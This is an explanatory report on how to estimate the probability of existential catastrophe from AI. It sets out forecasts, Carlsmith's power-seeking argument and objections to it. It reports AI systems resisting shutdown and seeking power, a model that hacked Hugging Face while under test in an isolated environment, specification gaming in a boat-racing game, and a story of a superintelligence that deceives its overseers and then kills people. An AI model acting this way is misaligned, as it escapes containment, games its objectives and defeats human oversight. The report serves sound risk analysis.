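# Estimating existential risk from AI by weighing arguments, objections and replies

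## What is being estimated and why it rests on arguments

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have estimated its probability, and their estimates vary widely. There are no past cases to count, so each estimate rests on arguments about what future AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will pursue and whether people will stay in control of them, even when the person giving the estimate doesn't state those arguments. Estimating the risk well means weighing the arguments, the objections to them and the replies to those objections.

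### The event

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In the second case, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems or a few people commanding them hold all the power that matters, and nobody else can ever take it back. A lesser catastrophe is one from which humanity can recover, however many people it kills. For example, an engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would be a lesser catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild and choose their own course.

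People in the field also use a looser, informal term, *p(doom)*, for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some of them mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the phrase in that title from an AI researcher and reasonably asks what could possibly be similarly bad. The definition above offers one answer, permanent loss of control, but a reader who rejects the comparison can estimate the probability of extinction alone.

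Probability estimates for different events are not directly comparable. Experts consulted by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. That is higher than many people's estimates of the chance of extinction over a longer period, but both can be right because a harm can be catastrophic without being existential.

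Risk analysts also treat probability as only one part of risk. Benthall writes risk as the product of the probability of the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. The estimate discussed here covers only the probability, not how bad the loss would be or what anyone should pay to avoid it.

### Credence, conditional probability and odds

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a commuter who thinks her train will probably be on time might have a credence of 0.2 that it will be late. A colleague who has seen the departures board may have a quite different credence about the same train, and neither has made a mistake, because they have different evidence.

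A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The commuter may think that if the train is late, she has a 0.5 chance of missing her nine o'clock meeting. In symbols,

P(missed | late) = P(missed and late) / P(late),

so her probability of both a late train and a missed meeting is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The 0.5 tells a listener nothing about how likely a late train is. The same goes for a probability of catastrophe "if superintelligence arrives", meaning AI far beyond human ability: it is silent on whether superintelligence will arrive.

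*Odds* are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: p / (1 − p). The commuter's 0.2 becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4, so by her estimate a fair bet on a late train would pay four pounds for every pound staked. Odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where large differences in confidence look small as percentages. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. His estimate gives odds of 9,999 to 1, about a hundred times as high as the 99 to 1 given by an estimate of 99%.

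### The dispute of September 2026

For years, it was mainly specialists who gave such figures. They became a public matter on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human goals, agreed publicly, saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

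Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026) recounts that dozens of members of the US Congress called for action and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Others suspected an organized campaign. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op", and the researcher Parker Thayer traced funding links between Anthropic's investors and the accounts that first spread Coxon's post. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats the whole extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

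The evidence for the marketing theory is mixed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate that offering, which would be surprising if it were meant as marketing. Motives also settle less than either camp supposed, because they bear on how far to trust a speaker's word. Someone who disregards Hubinger's testimony entirely still has no new reason to think the probability is low.

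Hubinger's number was in any case weak evidence on its own. The BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) observed that he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out, so a reader had nothing to check. Maxwell's version of the figure is also an estimate of something different. His article opens with a 10% chance "in the future" and "without proper safeguards", whereas Hubinger had written *more than* 10% within ten years, with no condition about safeguards.

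The older figures were not very reliable either. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field, has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

### Why frequencies cannot supply the answer

An insurer can estimate how likely a forty-year-old is to die this year by counting how many forty-year-olds died in earlier years. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold (2026) raises this objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, which urges people to stop giving numbers at all. Data on human extinction can never be collected, because nobody would survive to record it.

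One could use a broader set of cases, such as the extinctions of mammal species. A typical mammal species lasts on the order of a million years, which implies about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any given decade. But those species lived without AI, so their extinction rate applies to us only if AI makes no difference, which is the point in dispute. Someone else could count the species that a more capable competitor displaced and get a far higher number. The choice of frequency therefore depends on an argument about which group of cases AI resembles more, and it is better to state that argument openly.

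An argument can replace a claim that has no track record with several claims that have some evidence behind them. These claims, from which the argument draws its conclusion, are its *premises*. One such premise is that developers might fail to contain a capable system. Maxwell recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face while under test in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The incident fell far short of extinction, but it is direct evidence on containment, and incidents of that kind can be counted.

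Accepting an argument also limits which probabilities a person can consistently hold. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, she must consider the conclusion at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Someone who gives 0.3 to the premises jointly and 0.05 to the conclusion (illustrative numbers again) is inconsistent and must change at least one of those figures.

Arguments also show where two people disagree. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell sets out a case for precaution in numbered premises and asks anyone who rejects the conclusion to name the premise they reject. He concludes only that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precaution, which requires no more than a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that people cannot be confident of surviving. That is a much weaker claim than a 1%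 chance of extinction. An argument can therefore justify caution without establishing how likely catastrophe is.

### The case for risk and the doubt

The basic case for risk starts with the fact that several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including AI research. A system that helps to build its own successor might improve faster than anyone can follow. Developers train such a system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and hope that it learns to pursue the goals they intended. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a misaligned system would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even without any malice towards people. If it could also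 hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist shutdown, people might permanently lose control of it.

The basic doubt about this story is that being good at a task doesn't bring a wish to rule, and people build AI systems to carry out instructions. Present systems are also some way from the abilities the story needs. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that they cannot cause humanity to lose control, and adds that they would have to become much better at planning over long periods and at evading oversight. Developers would probably see smaller failures first and correct them. Even a real conflict of goals need not end in destruction, since rival states have lived alongside each other for generations. Someone who accepts all this can still want careful engineering, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, similarly distinguishes AI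 safety from AI doom.

Both paragraphs concern a system that slips out of human control, which is only one *route*, or way, in which AI could lead to existential catastrophe. People could also deliberately use a very capable AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a weapon with it. The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the main danger lies in the power that superintelligence would confer and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that they have ruled out the whole risk. The doubt about motives doesn't apply to this second route, because people supply the motive.

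### Gowers's layers

A first exchange of this sort rarely settles anything, because each side has answers to the other's opening points. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the British mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers sorts the arguments on any big issue into layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that come to mind when a person first thinks about the issue. The next layer holds the common replies to those arguments, the one above it holds the replies to those replies, and so on.

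His own bottom-layer argument was that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. A familiar rejoinder is that inner wants are unnecessary, since a chess program desires nothing and still reliably takes an undefended queen. A doubter can answer that the chess program pursues its aim only within one game, which is poor evidence that a general system would pursue an aim across the whole world. The remark about wants is called an *objection*, a reason to doubt a premise, an inference or a conclusion. The remark about chess is a *reply*, a reason to doubt an objection. An argument together with its objections, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on is a *chain*.

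Gowers compares people who stop at the bottom layer to climate deniers who repeat a point whose rebuttal anyone can find in seconds. The comparison makes the rejoinders about AI look a little stronger than they are, because many of them are conjectures about systems that do not exist yet, while rejoinders in climate science often rest on a century of measurements. Someone who has just come across a good rejoinder about AI should remember that there may be an answer to it as well.

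In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. The conversation was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he had offered "little more than level-1 arguments". At the time, climate change worried him more. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety, and that September he announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers writes that he joined its scientific advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He read about the Hugging Face incident and found parts of it disturbing. A colleague gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he finished within a day and thought better than he had expected.

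He now hopes to nudge others towards taking the problem seriously. He discusses a scheme for classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, but he gives no overall probability and calls himself "far too uncertain" to push any particular position. So he changed his mind without estimating a probability. He had found answers to his reasons for dismissing the risk, which can leave a person anywhere from mildly concerned to alarmed.

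Gowers says he long avoided reading about the subject because he feared what it would oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without working to reduce it. Most people have some such reason to stop following the objections and replies at a convenient point. Some of these reasons favour complacency, but someone whose friends or career depend on the danger being real has a motive to stop just after the reply that supports it.

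He does use one number, to explain why small changes matter. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point and the world population is a little over eight billion. If it meant a thousandth of an existing risk of, for example, 10%, the answer would be about 800,000. This kind of calculation needs a stated probability, which can be derived from a set of chains in the following steps.

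1. State the question, with the event, the period and any conditions.
2. Write the case for catastrophe as premises that together lead to the conclusion.
3. Follow each objection to its replies, and the replies to their answers, until nothing new turns up.
4. Turn each chain into a probability for the premise it concerns.
5. Multiply the probabilities of the premises, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.
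6. Combine the different routes to catastrophe, and the different ways of avoiding it, without counting any outcome twice.
7. Allow for the chance that the argument itself is mistaken, and compare the result with other people's forecasts.
8. Find the evidence that would change the estimate most.
9. Report the estimate along with its definition, its period and the reasoning behind it.

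## Stating the question and writing the case as premises

The answer to "How likely is AI to destroy us?" depends on what the question means. Two people with the same expectations about the future could answer 1% and 60% if the first had extinction in mind and the second a bad industrial accident. Making the question precise requires specifying which event counts, by what date it must happen, what "caused by AI" means, and what to assume about AI progress and human countermeasures.

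### Four choices that fix the question

One group of forecasters has answered several versions of the question, so their forecasts show how much these choices matter. According to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on settled questions. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

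The forecasters gave separate answers for two versions of the world in 2030. If progress is slow, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
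|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, though all the figures are for the same event. Moving the date from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the slow-progress figure by 25 and the rapid-progress figure by 10. Switching from slow to rapid progress multiplies the 2030 figure by more than 12 and the figures for later dates by 5.

Changing the event has an even larger effect. The same forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Depending on which event a journalist chose, they could therefore report that these experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or quite unlikely.

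Humanity might recover from either event, so neither is necessarily an existential catastrophe. The 10% threshold would also exclude a permanent loss of control in which few people died. The panel's figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe.

Small details of wording can also decide whether an event counts. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this did not meet the definition, because Anthropic had already released the models.

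A later date can only raise the probability, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so an estimate with no date is nearly useless to anyone else. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies a much more urgent danger than the panel's 10% by 2100, even setting aside that the two figures refer to different events.

The meaning of "caused by AI" is easy to overlook. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Some forecasters could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they thought it was becoming involved in every path to disaster. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial. The two groups disagreed partly about the future and partly about what counts as a cause. If a laboratory uses AI for routine data analysis and a deadly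 virus then escapes through a faulty door, few people would say the AI caused the escape.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to make the question more exact. It sets out five categories of scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, based on who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Someone who counts only killing that the AI intended leaves out the other four categories, and so excludes a massacre that a government orders and AI systems carry out.

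A loose definition can include events that the question was not meant to cover. In a comment on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares forecasts from two online platforms, a reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after the Chinese AI model DeepSeek went viral would count as a disaster. The reply was that the people who set the questions probably meant something more directly caused by AI, but two of the questions did not rule it out.

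The last choice is what to assume about progress and countermeasures. The panel's figures are conditional probabilities, so they do not say how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall probability would be

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid).

For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to slow progress and 0.3 to rapid progress, and who accepts the median expert's figures for 2050, gets 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. Including a moderate scenario would add another term to the sum.

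The panel's experts estimated what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" when asked in 2030 which scenario best matched the world. The average estimate was 23%. An earlier report described this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match the world, an error titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The figure therefore can't be used directly as the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

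Even a perfect reasoner can assign different probabilities to rapid progress happening and to the panel choosing "rapid". In titotal's example, a person gives rapid progress a probability of 0.23. She expects the panel to recognise it with probability 0.9 if it happens, and to announce it wrongly with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 0.36. The organisers corrected their wording, but nobody can now tell which question each respondent meant to answer.

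A commenter on that post objected that the panel's slow scenario already had household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. The slow-progress figures therefore don't describe a world in which AI stops improving.

Assumptions about countermeasures need the same care. The MIT and University of Queensland researchers mentioned earlier had experts rate 24 risks under two assumptions. MIT Sloan reports that the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm on current trajectories, but only five if people adopt reasonable, cost-effective precautions. An estimate that assumes no new precautions helps people decide whether precautions are worth taking, but it is a poor forecast because people usually respond to danger. The panel's forecasters disagreed on this point, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe could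 kill a tenth of humanity.

With all four choices made, a question might be, "What is the probability that, by the end of 2070, humanity permanently loses control of its future because AI systems seek power nobody meant them to have, given whatever progress and precautions actually occur?"

### Carlsmith's six premises

That is close to the question that the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out to answer. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

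- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

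He abbreviates this to "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model counts as a planner only if it chooses its own outputs in order to reach some objective, so writing a good business plan on request is not enough.

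Here are Carlsmith's premises in plain words. Each is a claim about what will be true by 2070, assuming the premises before it are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
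4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Together, the six premises imply that an existential catastrophe will have happened by 2070. A different kind of doubter might reject each premise. Someone who expects companies to get by with specialised tools that do no planning will reject the premise about incentives. Someone who trusts testing to expose dangerous systems before release will probably reject the premise about difficulty. A third person might accept that there will be a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and still expect governments to step in long before humanity lost control.

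Carlsmith uses two of the terms in special senses. There can be "incentives" to build something that nobody wants for its own sake. If people want tables and the cheapest tables happen to be flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Companies could likewise have incentives to build strategically aware planners if these were the cheapest way to get useful work done. Power-seeking counts as "unintended" only if it comes from a system's objectives rather than from a mistake. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price has failed at the job its designers gave it, but if it diverts the money to rent more computers for itself, it is pursuing a different objective.

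The premises account for human countermeasures, since laws, testing and emergency responses affect whether the later ones come true. All the premises also share a deadline, so a person who expects APS systems late should have less confidence in the remaining premises. If the systems first became affordable in 2068, everything else would have to happen within two years.

### Ten other arguments

Carlsmith deliberately covers only one kind of danger, leaving out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power and cases in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Grace and Young (2024) collect a broader set of arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The current version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, defines the outcomes it covers as human extinction and a drastic long-run limit on human influence, which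 is nearly the definition of existential catastrophe used here.

| Argument | Main claim | Relation to Carlsmith's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare gain the power to achieve them | Same danger |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass humans in the same way | Same danger, argued by analogy |
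| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, and so lose control of the future | Left out if nobody resists and no system seeks power |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Left out |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that most others would find catastrophic | Left out |
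| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and spreads access to them | Left out |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work, so powerful systems may do great unintended harm | Partly covered |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | Partly covered |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks | No particular danger specified |
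| Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give the outcome a substantial probability | Evidence for the conclusion, not a way for it to happen |

The list of ten arguments is a good check for omissions, but Grace and Young warn that some of them describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. Someone who gave each argument a probability and added up the results would count that catastrophe several times.

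The entries are also summaries, and most need more work before anyone can base an estimate on them. The premises of the argument about catastrophic tools are that some dangerous technologies are possible and that AI will speed up their development and widen access to them. The conclusion is that AI poses an existential risk. These premises may justify concern, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Grace and Young list two objections that identify the gaps: people may never use a technology that could destroy humanity, and such a technology may not be feasible soon. One way to fill the gaps is as follows.

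1. By 2070, it is feasible to build a technology, such as an engineered pathogen, that could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. AI enables someone to build it who otherwise could not have done so.
3. That person or group releases it, deliberately or by accident.
4. Defences fail to keep the result short of an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion now follows from the premises, and each of the two objections applies to a specific premise. A reader can also see how much the conclusion depends on defences, which the summary does not mention.

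### Few premises or many

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a much shorter argument than Carlsmith's, with only two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and the second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The advantage of this version is that anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise.

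Nearly the whole dispute is about one premise, that powerful AI systems would destroy humanity. Two people might both give it a probability of 0.1, one because she thinks AI systems will have harmless goals and the other because he thinks people will manage to switch off the harmful ones. A discovery about how AI systems acquire goals should affect their estimates quite differently. Splitting the premise into several would show this difference.

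Using more premises also creates problems. Carlsmith points out that people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each additional one lowers the final figure whether or not it adds a real doubt. People also find it hard to imagine vividly that all the earlier premises have come true, and if they fail to, they will judge the next one as if they still lived in today's world. But he adds that using few premises can hide how many things must happen together.

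He responded by stating the case in several ways. In an appendix, he reduces it to three premises and also restates it in positive terms, as reasons to expect that humanity will be fine. He found this cross-checking somewhat helpful, though he admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps. The method takes little effort, and a large gap between the versions' estimates would suggest that the wording had influenced them.

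A reasonable rule is to split a premise only when a sensible person could accept one part and doubt the other, or when different evidence bears on the parts. Carlsmith says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. By the same standard, a premise probably doesn't belong in someone's argument if learning it was false would leave her just as worried.

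### Three faults and their repair

The easiest fault to spot is a premise that contains two claims. Grace and Young's summary of the argument about competent non-aligned agents includes the premise that AI systems will be highly competent "and so gain the power to achieve their goals". Many people would accept that the systems will be highly competent but doubt that they will gain this power. One objection they list is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not beat all the others. Splitting the sentence at "and so" gives two separate premises, that people will build highly competent systems of this kind and that the systems' competence will bring them enough power.

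Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, makes such repairs to a short version of Carlsmith's case. One premise says that some AI systems will soon be capable enough to pose an existential risk. Hadshar splits it into four claims, all needed for the argument, about when the systems will arrive, how well they will perform important tasks, whether they will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and whether they will know that they are AI systems and be able to tell training from real use.

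Hadshar divides the premise about misalignment differently, into two ways a system could become misaligned. In *specification gaming*, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal isn't what they wanted. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles collecting points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Hadshar finds strong evidence that specification gaming occurs, though not in any catastrophic form, and calls the evidence for goal misgeneralization more speculative. Either would be enough to make a system misaligned, so treating both as necessary would make the argument look weaker than it is.

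Another fault is to include a premise that the conclusion does not need. People sometimes assume that an AI catastrophe requires one system to dominate the world, and then doubt the catastrophe because they doubt that any system could. Carlsmith leaves this assumption out. Many AI systems of similar strength could compete with one another and still exclude humans from power, just as humans control the fate of chimpanzees although no single human rules the world. One way to test a premise is to suppose that it is false and ask whether the catastrophe could still happen. If it easily could, the premise should be deleted or widened. Here, "one system takes control" becomes "one or more AI systems take control".

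The premise about strong incentives is a harder case, because Carlsmith concedes that someone might build APS systems without them, for example out of scientific curiosity, and that systems falling short of his definition might also seek power. He keeps the premise and treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. His three-premise version drops the premise, but he then becomes somewhat less confident in the premise about difficulty, because without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying.

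Whether a premise is needed can also depend on how the event is defined. Carlsmith thinks of an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity. On that definition, his last premise is a substantive claim, since someone might hope that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. In this report, a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control counts as an existential catastrophe, so the premise is true by definition and can be dropped.

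An argument can fail because a term changes meaning between premises, and this fault is hard to notice. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) find it in what they regard as the standard argument. Its premises are that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second requires only *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it means the same thing in both, they hold that at least one premise is false.

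The ambiguity can be removed by choosing one meaning, writing it into every premise and checking whether each premise is still believable. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems does much of this. It refers to tasks, plans and models of the world, and he remarks that very little will depend on the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon's worry can then be restated without the ambiguous word, as a debatable question about his premises: would a system able to plan a route to power also reconsider whether it wanted power?

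A similar slip can occur with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which philosophers call the *orthogonality thesis*. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* explains that the usual arguments for this claim aim to show only that almost any combination of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. But an argument for a high probability of catastrophe depends on which combinations are likely. It is possible for a surgeon to hate all patients, but we can infer little from that about the surgeon at the local hospital, whom a medical school selected and trained. The argument therefore needs a separate premise, supported by evidence about the methods developers actually use, that those methods are likely to produce systems with harmful goals.

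## Following each objection to its replies

Once someone has written the case for catastrophe as premises, she can identify which part of the case each objection would weaken. Two objections can seem equally strong but justify quite different changes to her estimate.

### Three kinds of objection

Suppose a fire alarm rings in an office and Ana concludes that the building is on fire. Ben says the noise is somebody's ringtone. Carla agrees that the alarm is ringing but remembers that the caretaker tests it at this time every Tuesday. Dev has just walked through every room and found no smoke.

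Ben denies Ana's premise. Carla accepts the premise but denies that it supports the conclusion, because on a Tuesday the alarm would be ringing with or without a fire. Dev ignores the alarm and argues for the opposite conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock, who studied how new information can defeat a good reason for a belief, called Carla's kind of point an *undercutting* defeater and Dev's a *rebutting* one. Because "rebuttal" can also mean any reply, *opposing argument* is a clearer name for Dev's point.

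If Carla is right, a fire is as likely as at any other moment. Dev's search gives Ana a reason to think it is less likely than that. The same difference appears in an estimate of AI risk, which is a weighted sum of two cases, as it was for slow and rapid progress. Here, all the premises are true in one case and at least one is false in the other.

Suppose someone gives the premises a joint probability of 0.5, and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.6 if they are all true and 0.02 if they are not. Her total probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31. If an objection makes her halve her credence in the premises, the total falls to about 0.17. An undercutting objection lowers the 0.6 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Even if it succeeds completely, it only lowers the 0.6 to 0.02, the probability she would have given without the argument, so her total can't fall below 0.02. An opposing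 argument can bring her total below 0.02, because it can lower the 0.02 as well.

Carlsmith's six premises guarantee his conclusion, so no objection can undercut the step from one to the other. An objection that seems to find a gap in the reasoning is a doubt about one of the premises, often the one that says power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. An argument against the conclusion must also lower confidence in a premise. Someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable because humanity has survived every technology so far still has to work out which of the six premises she now believes less.

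### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He put his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered on 23 November.

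*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the first of Pinker's four arguments in full before answering it. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull humans, smart humans and AI to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

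This is a natural view for someone with Pinker's background. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) points to his work on regular and irregular verbs, which involves the details of mental mechanisms. The view also has support from philosophers. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject linear models of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others.

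The objection has two parts. The first is that if intelligence isn't a single quantity, we can't infer from steady improvement on today's tasks that AI will surpass people at whatever it would take to seize power. The second part denies the premise that a clever enough system could work out everything it needed just by thinking, because some things have to be learned by observation. Even a brilliant chemist has to test a new drug on patients to learn its side effects.

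Alexander replies that he needs only a common-sense ranking, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He also brings up Pinker's record of predictions. In a 2022 debate, Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

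Alexander then defends a general scale. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and in comparisons between species. The pattern also appears across generations of AI models. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to expect that at today's level or just below the human level.

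Alexander's reply is strongest against the prediction that AI would keep failing at simple things. It is weaker against the objection that AI's abilities would be uneven, because abilities that tend to improve together could still include some that stay below the human level for a long time, and a bid for power might fail because of one missing ability. The evidence about *g* doesn't address whether AI would need to run experiments. But Alexander's argument doesn't require AI to be omniscient, and a system that had to run experiments might run them faster than people do, or persuade people to run them.

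Pinker began his November answer with one of the endings of *AI 2027*. In it, a superintelligence cures most diseases, waits until people think they have made it safe, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The story is easy to criticize because every added detail makes it less probable, but showing that it is far-fetched barely changes the risk estimate, because a catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

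The point about mechanisms is a stronger objection. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the two essays, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". A mechanism has to suit the job, so more intelligence would not bring more of every power, as more of an elixir would. People also chose the tests on which AI models improve together, often because somebody can check the answers. On this view, solving Navier–Stokes is weak evidence that a model could keep power against governments trying to stop it.

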